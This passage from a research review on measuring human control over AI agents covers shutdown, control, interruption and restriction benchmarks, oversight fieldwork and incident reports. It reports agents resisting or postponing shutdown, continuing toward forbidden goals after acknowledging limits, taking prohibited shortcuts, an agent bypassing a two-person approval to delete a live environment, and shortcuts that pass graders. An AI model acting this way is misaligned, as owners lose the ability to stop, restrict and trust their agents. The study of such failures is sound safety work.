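A model may behave better when it recognises an evaluation. To see how recognisable their tests were, Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average score was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. It was 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave a reference set of transcripts from real use.

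Recorded developer sessions are therefore the more convincing test material. The shutdown request still stands out, since the SWE-chat sessions scored only 0.43 before it appeared. The scores also measure what outside judges could recognise, and the model under test may have noticed more or less.

### What a stop response leaves open

ShutdownMod scores how a model responds to the shutdown request but does not score the state in which it leaves the work. A model that stops halfway through changing a set of files gets the same score as one that leaves them in a consistent state. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine but postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". The scoring rules count this as non-compliance, which is right if the owner needed an immediate halt. An owner who only wanted to free up a machine might have preferred to receive the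 finished repair.

The test also begins only when the shutdown request arrives. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would look fully compliant. The test therefore leaves much of corrigibility unexamined, including whether the agent is honest with its programmers and repairs broken safety measures.

### ControlBench

ControlBench covers a wider range of control signals, including stops, overrides and restrictions. Li and colleagues built it from 900 tasks in six risk categories, such as evading compliance rules and gathering information about internal systems. Each task has an objective, a control condition, a forbidden behaviour and a criterion for judging the run. The agent fails to yield if it completes or materially advances the forbidden behaviour despite the control condition.

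An OpenClaw agent running on GPT-5.2 failed to yield in 63% of the tasks. Adding publicly available safety skills, which are packaged guidance and tools for the agent, reduced this to 58%. With a system that selects skills automatically, the rate was 59%. For internal information gathering tasks, it stayed at 90% or above in all three settings. Li and colleagues observed that agents often acknowledged a restriction and then continued towards the forbidden goal.

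The safeguards may have helped even less than these numbers suggest, because the agent without them had more time in which to fail. It had 900 seconds per session and up to eight retries, compared with 600 seconds and five retries for the other two.

It is also unclear what the score measures. Li and colleagues generated candidate tasks with methods for tricking models into harmful behaviour, including role play and innocent-looking disguises. An agent can pass such a task by refusing a harmful request at the outset, or by starting work and then obeying a control signal. The benchmark scores both the same, although only the second shows that a person can stop the agent. A test of obedience alone would have to apply the signal to harmless work, for example by having an owner tell the complaints agent to stop sending.

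The score also doesn't measure usefulness, which Li and colleagues' own definition of controllability requires, so an agent that never did anything would get a perfect score. To rule this out, the benchmark would need to include runs without a control signal and score the quality of the agent's work in them.

The experiment shows that adding skills as guidance had little effect on one agent in these tasks. The results also do not count against outside enforcement, because the skills mostly influence what the agent chooses to do and, according to Li and colleagues, do not provide a binding stop.

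### Ordinary work with a forbidden shortcut

Agents can also cross a limit when there is no attacker or harmful request. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-style computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually prohibited. The models did each task under eight conditions, which varied factors such as whether anyone was watching, how much was at stake and whether the official procedure could succeed. Each combination of model, task and condition was run three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

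The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these runs, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85%. The overall rate covers all eight conditions, two of which permitted the shortcut, so it is not purely a rate of violations.

Blocking the official procedure, so that only the forbidden shortcut could complete the task, had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. A harness can put an agent in the same position when it refuses an action, because the agent loses the route it was using while the task remains unfinished. Outside enforcement may therefore depend most on the agent's willingness to yield just after the harness blocks an action.

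Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues score task completion separately from use of the shortcut. This makes it possible to tell whether an agent completed the work within the rules or by breaking them, which is not possible with ControlBench. When the official procedure is blocked, an agent that respects the limit cannot complete the task, so a low completion rate is a good sign in that case.

### The cost of training agents to yield

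If willingness varies this much, developers may want to train for it directly. Thorstad warns that this can impose a "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Thorstad's example is a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Such an agent has no reason to resist a shutdown just to keep running.

In one experiment, agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that lengthens the game. Suppose the short game allows one coin and the long game two. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects two coins. An agent trained to be neutral about the game's length chooses each length half the time and collects 1.5 coins on average. The neutral agent's loss grows with the number of extra coins in the long game.

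Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not register this loss. It divides the coins collected by the most that the agent could have collected in a game of that length, and then averages over the lengths:

Usefulness = Σ P(length) × (expected coins at that length ÷ most coins possible at that length)

The neutral agent collects every available coin at either length, so its usefulness is 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 1, the highest possible score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

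## The view that control must leave useful work at a bearable cost

Suppose the complaints agent loses its permission to send and switches to writing drafts as asked, but the drafts are so poor that someone has to rewrite them all. The limit worked and the agent complied, but the next time some replies promise too much, the owner may let them go out, because using the control caused more trouble than the mistakes it prevented.

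Supporters of a third view argue that control includes the quality and cost of the work after an intervention, because an owner who cannot bear the cost of using a control does not have it in practice.

### How people respond to burdensome controls

Claude Code users once had to approve commands one at a time by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or turned off approval prompts for shell commands.

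Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By contrast, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people do use a control when they are judging something larger than a single command.

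Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and many of the approved commands were surely harmless. The figures on skipped checks are harder to dismiss, because those users were doing their own work. Technical barriers can also be a burden. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability.

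Supporters of outside enforcement could reply that this affects whether people adopt a mechanism, not whether it works. That is fair for an emergency stop, which an owner may need once a year, but less convincing for everyday restrictions, because they stop working when the owner switches them off.

### InterruptBench

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents work after a person changes a request. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, contains 165 web tasks on five kinds of site, including an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. By default, a run can make up to 30 calls to the model.

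For each task, a language model rewrote the original request to make it faulty, and wrote a message from the user that put it right. There are three kinds of message:

- An **addition** supplies a detail that was missing.
- A **revision** corrects a mistake, such as a wrong date.
- A **retraction** removes an unnecessary condition.

The faulty request and the message together mean the same as the original request, so the original automatic checks still apply. The researchers also reviewed every message to confirm that the agent needed it to solve the task.

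To decide when to interrupt, they first let the agent work on the faulty request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the run and inserted the message 60% of the way through. If the first run took 20 actions, the message arrived after the twelfth. They used the uninterrupted run as the baseline and checked it against the corrected request, even though the agent never received the message in that run.

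The main measure is a success curve, which gives the share of runs that succeed within *k* actions of the interruption:

SR(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ *k*]

Here *N* is the number of runs, and τᵢ is the number of actions run *i* took to succeed after the interruption. The term 1[τᵢ ≤ *k*] equals 1 if the run succeeded within *k* actions and 0 otherwise. If 40 of 100 runs succeed within five actions, SR(5) is 0.4.

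For all three kinds of message, success rates rose quickly for about ten actions and then flattened. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in about 50% of tasks by the tenth action and 55% by the thirtieth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. Three open-weight models ended between 23% and 30%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the pattern is more useful today than the exact percentages. It suggests that an owner who sees no result within ten actions of a correction gains little by waiting for another twenty.

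One failure shows what adapting involves. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the map's form, so the agent reported times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and recalculated the route before answering.

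### Where the extra tokens went

Zou and colleagues also compared the number of output tokens (the text the model writes) in the interrupted run and the baseline. They grouped the tasks by whether each run succeeded. For additions, the table gives the number of tasks, followed by the average difference in tokens per task.

| Model | Only the interrupted run succeeded | Both succeeded | Both failed | Only the baseline succeeded |
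|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 (−93) | 21 (+159) | 73 (+351) | 1 (+312) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 (−124) | 18 (−897) | 88 (+1,128) | 4 (+8,584) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 (+331) | 11 (−188) | 99 (+2,624) | 3 (+1,808) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35 (−239) | 14 (−78) | 111 (+304) | 5 (+1,270) |
| Qwen3 | 32 (+103) | 12 (−218) | 119 (+51) | 2 (−275) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 27 (+165) | 9 (+6) | 124 (+36) | 5 (+1,116) |

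On average, Haiku wrote about 1,700 more tokens per task when interrupted, and Sonnet about 670 more. For each model, at least 90% of the net increase came from continued work on tasks that it failed with or without the interruption. When the interrupted run succeeded, the correction added few tokens or saved some. The large numbers in the last column are based on one to five tasks per model, so they are weak evidence.

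Revisions and retractions usually reduced the total number of tokens written. Opus wrote about 785 fewer tokens per task after a revision and 1,061 fewer after a retraction, probably because the baseline agent kept searching for something that only the faulty request described. The baseline is therefore a poor measure of how many tokens it takes to change course, since the baseline agent pursued the wrong request to the end.

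### What InterruptBench does not test

The interruptions in InterruptBench only supply information and leave the agent's earlier progress valid, so they make success more likely. In a version with up to three messages per task, Opus succeeded in 5% of tasks when it received no messages and 42% when it received all three. When the shop owner withdraws permission, success becomes less likely because the agent loses its usual way of finishing.

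The benchmark also does not test whether the agent still acts on the old instruction. No software blocks such actions, and the checks measure only whether the agent reached the final goal. An agent that ordered the wrong item before the right one could pass some of these checks.

Output tokens are a poor measure of cost. At each step, the harness sends the model the whole conversation again, and the provider charges for that input, usually at a discount for text it has already processed. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, analysed eight models on software repair tasks and found that input drove the total cost. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they studied more closely, the discounted rereading of earlier text was the largest cost in every phase of the work. An agent that adapts by opening many long pages could therefore look cheap on InterruptBench but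 be expensive to run.

The results on timing also need caution. Zou and colleagues varied the interruption point from 20% to 80% of the original run and concluded that later interruptions help large models and hurt smaller ones. Opus improved from 47% to 57%, but Sonnet fell from 47% to 42%. Haiku and DeepSeek have identical results on every site at three of the four interruption points, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

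### Boundary-Bench

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what happens when restrictions do take something away. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, adds security rules to the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They tested 12 pairs of a model and a harness, such as Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, at three policy levels:

- **Control** has no added restrictions. The agent works as the computer's administrator, with full access to files and the internet.
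- **Non-root** removes the administrator's privileges and changes nothing else.
- **NIST-derived high** takes its name from the US standards agency whose catalogue of security controls inspired it. It allows connections to 205 listed internet domains, makes most of the file system read-only and blocks every way of regaining privileges.

The operating system enforces these rules on the agent and on any program it starts. Before each run, automatic probes tried to break the rules, and the run went ahead only if every rule held. Each pair attempted each task three times at each level, for a total of 9,612 runs.

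Two numbers describe how much a policy hurts. Let SR(ℓ) be the percentage of runs that succeed under policy ℓ, and C(ℓ) the average model charge per task. Then:

Change in success = SR(ℓ) − SR(control)

Cost inflation = 100 × (C(ℓ) − C(control)) ÷ C(control)

Under the strictest policy, all 12 pairs solved fewer tasks and cost more, but the amounts varied widely. The table shows five of the pairs, with the cost of one pass through all 89 tasks. The change in tasks solved is in percentage points, and the change in cost is a percentage of the pair's normal cost.

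| Model | Success, control → strictest | Cost, control → strictest | Change in success | Cost inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% → 74.2% | $45.59 → $58.88 | −9.7 points | +29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% → 63.3% | $24.60 → $30.27 | −15.7 points | +23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
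| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% → 55.1% | $113.89 → $138.21 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

Grok 4.5 kept most of its success but became far more expensive, while Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell much more and its cost rose modestly. Under the strictest policy, Grok still solved more tasks for less money. Sonnet's cost increase looks small partly because Sonnet was already expensive. An owner choosing an agent should therefore look at the final success rate and cost as well as the changes, since the changes alone might lead an owner on a tight budget to prefer Sonnet.

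Cost can also rise where success does not fall, so a test should record both. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times with and without the strictest policy on a program-compiling task. The model succeeded about 84% of the time either way, but the median cost nearly tripled with the policy. On a second task, training an image classifier, cost also tripled, while success fell from 90% to 29%. Nearly all the added cost came from building substitutes for tools or data that the policy had made unavailable.

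On the tasks that remained possible, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. Agents seldom gave up, and the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. An owner who tightens security without raising the time limit should therefore expect more unfinished work.

### Impossible tasks and faulty graders

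A low score after a restriction can mean that the agent adapted badly or that the restriction made the task impossible. To tell these apart, Davidovich and colleagues tried each task's official solution under the strictest policy. It still worked for 50 tasks, and for another 32 they wrote a new solution that obeyed the rules. The remaining seven had no permitted solution. Six required the agent to write to a protected part of the file system, for example by installing a program in a system folder. The seventh needed a file from Hugging Face, a website that was not on the list of allowed domains.

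An agent should stop safely when a task is impossible, but the benchmark gives no credit for doing so. The seven tasks also distort the cost comparison. Subtracting the published totals shows that Grok spent about $1.28 per pass on them without restrictions and about $48 under the strictest policy. That increase makes up about 60% of Grok's added cost. Sonnet's spending on the same tasks rose only from about $10 to $13. With those tasks removed, Grok's loss of success shrinks to 2.4 points and its cost increase falls from the headline 167% to 68%, so much of the headline increase came from Grok's repeated attempts at impossible tasks.

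The audit also found five graders that could reject correct work. One task requires a working copy of the database program SQLite. Under the strictest policy, agents built it in their own workspace, but the grader checked only where an administrator would have installed it and failed all 36 runs. After the researchers widened the search, 29 passed. Repairing a second grader raised the pass count on its task from 0 to 7 of 36, and repairing the other three changed nothing. The headline results use the original graders, so they slightly overstate the policy's harm.

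A grader can also pass runs that should fail. The task with the missing Hugging Face file asks for a count of the tokens in a dataset, and its grader only searches the answer for the expected number. In one run, the network rules blocked the download and the agent counted nothing, but it submitted the correct number, possibly from memory. Thirteen runs passed by submitting that number. Anyone who adds restrictions to an existing benchmark needs to check for both kinds of error, because the original graders were written for unrestricted agents.

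### Restrictions that nobody announces

In Boundary-Bench, the limits apply from the first action and no one intervenes partway through, so the agent never has to abandon a plan that was permitted when it began or lose earlier work. The agent isn't told the rules and discovers them only through ordinary error messages, such as a refused connection. The results therefore show how much hidden limits hinder useful work, and a change that the owner announces may have a different effect.

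Results from Google researchers suggest that explaining a refusal helps the agent. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for each task and conventional software enforce them. The agent saw the rules in advance and received a reason for every refusal. On 108 long office tasks, its success rate stayed within 4% of an unrestricted agent's, and after most refusals it found a permitted action within one retry. On tasks where both agents succeeded, the restricted agent needed about 20% fewer turns.

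An obvious weakness of this comparison is that Sapien fits its rules to the task, while Boundary-Bench applies the same rules to every task. Even with the explanations, Sapien increased the average task time from 548 to 679 seconds, mostly because writing the rules took about two and a half minutes.

### The parts of owner cost

Both benchmarks count what the model uses, which is only one part of owner cost.

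**Model charges** should include failed runs, since the owner pays for those too. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues, 2026) does this for electricity, dividing the energy used in all runs by the number of runs that succeed. The same calculation in dollars gives $1.85 per solved task for Grok under the strictest policy, and $2.82 for Sonnet. The ratio is undefined when no run succeeds, as *FilingLoop* (2026) notes for a similar measure. Missing data can make an agent look cheap, so *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, treats unreported usage as missing, not as zero.

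**Delay** is how long the owner waits for a result. It differs from the agents' total working time, because ten agents that each work for an hour in parallel keep the owner waiting for only an hour. Delay should include the time spent on control, such as Sapien's rule-writing.

**Lost work** is finished work that the owner can no longer use, plus any work the agent repeats. After a temporary tool failure, the harness can repeat the whole task or only part of it. In tests on one model, Panigrahy and colleagues found that repeating only the interrupted turn used the least energy per success. An intervention may leave less work to reuse than a tool failure does, because some earlier work may conflict with the new limit.

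**Repair** means correcting what the agent did wrong, for example by apologizing to a customer who was promised something impossible. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) separates the cost of checking an agent's output from the cost of redoing it. If doing the task by hand costs *C*, redoing it costs κ*C*, where κ is 1 for a fresh start and lower if the person can build on what the agent produced. A pass-or-fail grade therefore misses the value of a usable half-finished draft.

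Human attention is often the largest part of the cost. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, an expert took 109 minutes on average to review a result, at a cost of $86. Grok's model charges in Boundary-Bench were about $1.39 per task under the strictest policy. The two sets of tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the gap is large enough that one extra review can cost more than any plausible saving on tokens. Users also emphasize attention in their accounts of cost, which the next view covers.

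*Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the burden by dividing the human work needed to use and supervise an agent by the work of doing the task without it. If the ratio is above 1, the agent makes more work than it saves. Measuring it requires real people, but many benchmarks use a language model to play the user. *SecondChance* counts a simulated user's turns but does not treat them as human effort.

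Some costs, such as those of configuring a sandbox and keeping it up to date, do not belong to any single run. The owner should spread them over all the runs the sandbox protects.

### One score or several

Testers can combine success and cost into a single score or report them separately. A single score is easier to use, but someone has to decide how much money a given amount of success is worth.

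A tester could combine the changes measured in Boundary-Bench into one penalty by adding the points of success lost to the cost inflation, converted to points. If each 10% of inflation counts as half a point, Grok's penalty is 7.1 + 8.4 = 15.5 and Sonnet's is 18.3 + 1.1 = 19.4, so Grok does better. If each 10% counts as a full point, the penalties are 23.8 and 20.4, and Sonnet does better, even though it solved fewer tasks for more money.

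Using actual dollars avoids that mistake, but the result still depends on the weights. The table gives the net value of one pass under the strictest policy, assuming the owner gains a fixed amount from each solved task and pays only model charges.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost | Net value at $1 per task | At $10 | At $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48 | $15.41 | **$33** | $465 | $7,185 |
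| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56⅓ | $30.27 | $26 | $533 | $8,420 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66 | $58.88 | $7 | **$601** | $9,841 |
| Grok 4.5 | 66⅔ | $123.49 | −$57 | $543 | **$9,877** |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49 | $138.21 | −$89 | $352 | $7,212 |

Luna is the best choice if a solved task is worth $1, Sol if it is worth $10, and Grok if it is worth $150. Terra is best only at values between about $1.80 and $3. Sonnet is never best, because other agents solve more tasks for less money.

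Agents can be compared using a frontier instead of a single score. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent matches or beats it on both success and cost while doing strictly better on at least one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares agents this way so that users can choose according to their own budgets. In one of its science benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. An owner can choose between these two, but the frontier still excludes agents like Sonnet in the table, which would be a poor choice whatever the owner's budget.

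A frontier still depends on which tasks are in the test. On all 89 tasks, Grok is on the frontier because it solved slightly more than Sol. On the 82 possible tasks, the two tie at 79.3% and Sol is cheaper, so Grok drops off the frontier. The published rates imply that Grok passed five of its 21 runs on the seven impossible tasks and Sol passed three, so Grok's whole lead comes from two extra passes on tasks that the audit had judged impossible. Either a grader credited work that the agent had not done, or the agent found a solution that the audit had missed.

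Changing the weights in a score does not always change the ranking. *DMAIC-Bench* recalculated its scores with 11 other formulas, and the leader and the top three stayed the same every time. In *SQBench* (2026), a test of agents on 220 workplace tasks, changing the weights mainly moved agents in the middle of the ranking and around tenth place. Weights matter most when one agent performs better and another is cheaper, which is common after a restriction. A tester who publishes a single score can recalculate it with several sets of weights and report which positions change.

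*IHBench* (2026) tests voice agents by interrupting conversations, and it grades how well the agent fulfils the task separately from how well it recovers from the interruption.

Violations are the hardest part to include in a single score. If the formula subtracts a fixed amount for each unauthorised e-mail, an agent can offset the penalty by finishing more work or using fewer tokens. Ignoring a limit is often the way to finish with the fewest resources, since a complaints agent that keeps sending e-mails despite the limit needs nobody to review and send its drafts. A test should therefore report violations separately and compare success and resource use only among runs in which the agent respected the limit.

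## The view that control belongs to people and organisations

Suppose the shop with the complaints agent has a stop button that works every time. One evening, the agent starts granting refunds to people who never bought anything. The employee on duty is watching log entries scroll past and takes an hour to spot the pattern. Even then, she can't tell whether it is a fault or a new refund policy. Only the owner may stop the agent, and the owner is on a flight. The button would pass any test of stop time, coverage or persistence, but nobody is in a position to use it that evening.

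Supporters of a fourth view say that control belongs to the whole arrangement of agent, software, staff and rules about who may do what. They call this arrangement sociotechnical, meaning that its results depend on how people and technology work together. The same button would give the shop control if the employee knew the refund policy, had permission to halt the agent and received an alert about unusual refunds, which is the only one of the three that requires changing the software.

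This view changes how to read published measurements. For example, OpenAI's 35-second figure excludes the time before the decision to stop, which can be far longer.

If people at the shop chose not to stop its agent, the shop arguably still had control, just as a train has an emergency brake even when nobody pulls it. This argument is less convincing if an employee was not allowed to press the stop button or the owner never saw the problem. A test that leaves out the employee and the owner measures the equipment, not the shop's ability to stop its agent.

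### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. They divide effective oversight into four components:

- Knowledge of what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its settings change.
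- Observation of the agent's steps as well as its results.
- Control over how the agent works, for example by limiting its tools or requiring approval.
- Intervention in time to pause, redirect, undo or shut down the work.

"Control" is used narrowly here, and human control over an agent requires all four. Passi and Singh found that developers mostly emphasise intervention, even though it depends on the other three. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

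One case from the laboratory shows why observation matters. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and would have passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer, since the result alone would have given them no reason to intervene.

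Even a well-chosen check can miss errors. In another task, agents had to work out when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate, because it quickly shows whether the agent has used the wrong data. But Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The legs still alternate on the plot after this shift, so the error goes unnoticed.

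Reading the full log of an agent system is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

The laboratory's staff examine runs after they finish, so the fieldwork does not show anyone trying to stop a running agent. The cases show how a failure can escape notice, but not how often this happens or which of the four components matters most.

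Passi and Singh also recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun, and give those people the time and training to do it. Otherwise the operator may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

### Incidents in which the stop came from outside

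Some incident reports do describe people trying to stop agents. Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into 12 types of failure, with some incidents belonging to several types. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. The system was working with high autonomy in 54 of these. In 42 incidents, someone tried to stop the system, override it or hand the work to a person, but this did not restore control.

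When users regained control, they generally did so from outside the interface they had been using to give instructions. In Germany, police entered an apartment to unplug an Alexa speaker that was playing loud music while its owner was away. Summer Yue had to reach her computer because she could not stop her e-mail agent from her phone. At an Australian telecommunications company, a bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Wang and colleagues cite only these three cases and do not count how common the pattern was. The cases still give owners a good reason to set up a second way of stopping an agent and to test it before they need it.

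An incident at Amazon counts against treating the technology as secondary. The company had a sensible rule that two people must approve changes to its live systems, but its software did not enforce the rule on its coding agent, Kiro. While fixing a bug, Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the second approval. It deleted and recreated an environment, which took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours.

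Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well, so the categories are reasonably clear. The underlying reports are a bigger problem, because neither database records how autonomously the system was working, how many actions it had taken since the last human input or whether an approval step existed. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total. Like Perez's set, the collection contains few stops that prevented all harm.

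### What users write about supervising agents

Users' accounts cover more ordinary experience. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described using OpenClaw, the program behind Yue's agent. They used a language model to identify something the writer of each post cared about, such as autonomy or affordability, and to classify whether the experience had supported it ("met") or undermined it. The model also identified an outcome of using the agent in 44,767 posts. The table shows five of the nine kinds of outcome.

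| Outcome in the post | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Whether the agent did the task well | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and other resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Work of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

The differences look large partly because of how the categories are defined. Ma and colleagues define exposure to risk as harm that a writer reported or clearly anticipated. A satisfied user's post would therefore rarely count, so the 10.7% is not the share of users who feel safe.

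The figure for supervision is more informative when set beside another one. Among all posts about approval steps and points where a user can intervene, 67.7% described the writer's value as met. Users therefore do not seem to object to oversight as such. Ma and colleagues explain the contrast by separating three things that people often lump together:

- A gate is a limit that the user sets once and that holds without anyone watching. One user ran OpenClaw on a rented server so that it could not reach personal files.
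- A record lets the user check the work afterwards.
- A request needs an answer while the agent is working. One user complained that the agent kept asking permission for things the user had already told it to do. Another never saw the approval dialogs, because the agent ran on a machine without a screen.

Gates and records take little of the user's time during a run, while requests interrupt it. Good enforcement from outside the agent can therefore reduce the work people must do to keep control, so the first and fourth views are less opposed than they seem.

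These percentages describe posts, and one person may have written many of them. People who write about OpenClaw on Reddit are also unlikely to be typical owners. The language model's labels matched the human coders' labels 90% to 99% of the time. This probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the coders could see its labels as they worked and the researchers had used the same 400 posts to develop their definitions.

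### What the products allow people to change

An owner with ample time and authority still depends on the settings a product offers. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 by setting permissions, giving the agents tasks and observing what they did. The products mostly offered a choice between frequent approval prompts and automatic review by a language model, which users could hardly inspect or adjust.

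Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw access to a folder from within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. New sessions started without that access, but reopening an old session restored it. When they set a tool to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, Claude still created an e-mail draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. The agent could open Gmail there, although the same action needed approval in the ordinary chat. OpenAI's Codex was more transparent. Automatic review was a visible setting and was off by default, but users could only turn it on or off for all tools at once.

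Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems, most of them from academic papers. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. The other four would clearly let the shop owner withdraw permission to send halfway through the complaints.

Companies can change these products at any time, so the individual findings may already be out of date. Michael and Roesner could not see the internal code. Their trials show which settings exist but not whether ordinary users find and understand them.

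A setting or review step may also fail to restrict what an agent does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, in which a person's rejection is recorded but the action can still run, from an effective gate, in which the rejection changes what the system can do next. A tester can tell which one a system has by rejecting an action and checking whether it still runs. Jarmak also warns that a reviewer can look ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed.

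### Planting errors to test the overseer

Developers can see how often users approve, reject or interrupt an agent's work, as in Anthropic's figures on how Claude Code users respond to permission prompts and plans. Such figures are hard to interpret alone, because someone who never interrupts may have a reliable agent or may have stopped paying attention. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often the user should have interrupted.

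A trial with planted errors provides that information. Testers mix known mistakes into an agent's otherwise correct work and record what the overseer does. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, would count human oversight as a safeguard only after such a trial at a realistic workload. The measurements would include:

- the share of planted errors that the overseer detects
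- how often the overseer intervenes when nothing is wrong
- automation bias, the tendency to accept an answer because a machine produced it
- the overseer's workload
- how quickly a concern reaches someone who can act
- whether the overseer has the authority to act.

A reviewer who cannot block or reverse the action fails, no matter how many errors they notice. Srivastava would also reject a team's measurement of its own oversight when the possible harm is severe or irreversible.

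Evaluations have to report false alarms alongside detection, because an overseer who stops everything catches every error. In Anthropic's coding study, 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. Refusing 13.6% of all commands at random would have produced the same result, so the figure is evidence of skill only if the same testers refused harmless commands less often.

Srivastava breaks a successful intervention into three steps. Let *d* be the probability that the overseer detects a failure, *t* the probability of intervening in time once they have detected it, and *c* the probability that a timely intervention contains the failure. Then:

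P(failure detected and contained in time) = *d* × *t* × *c*

Suppose the shop's employee detects 90% of wrongful refund runs, reaches someone with authority in time in half of those cases, and the stop button then works 95% of the time. The shop contains 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 43%, of the failures. A perfect button would raise this only to 45%. If the employee could press the button herself and *t* rose to 0.9, the shop would contain 77%. This example supports the fourth view, but the formula also supports the first, because if the button never works, *c* is zero and attentive staff cannot make up for it.

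A containment rate of 43% means 43% less harm only if, among other conditions, the failures that people catch are as harmful as the ones they miss. An overseer who mostly catches harmless mistakes prevents much less harm.

Srivastava has not run such a trial, and the worked example in *R-BED* uses invented data. Rare errors would make one difficult to run. If the complaints agent makes a serious mistake in one reply out of 200, a trial that plants 20 errors at that rate needs 4,000 replies, which take over 33 hours to review at 30 seconds each. Even if the overseer caught 18 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would run from about 68% to 99%. Planting errors in one reply out of five would give quicker results, but it would also keep the overseer unusually alert.

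### Before and after a limit on Moltbook

Records from a live service can show what happens when an organisation imposes a limit on real agents. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Each agent regularly downloads a file of instructions from the site and follows them, so the site's operators can influence the behaviour of more than 100,000 agents that belong to other people.

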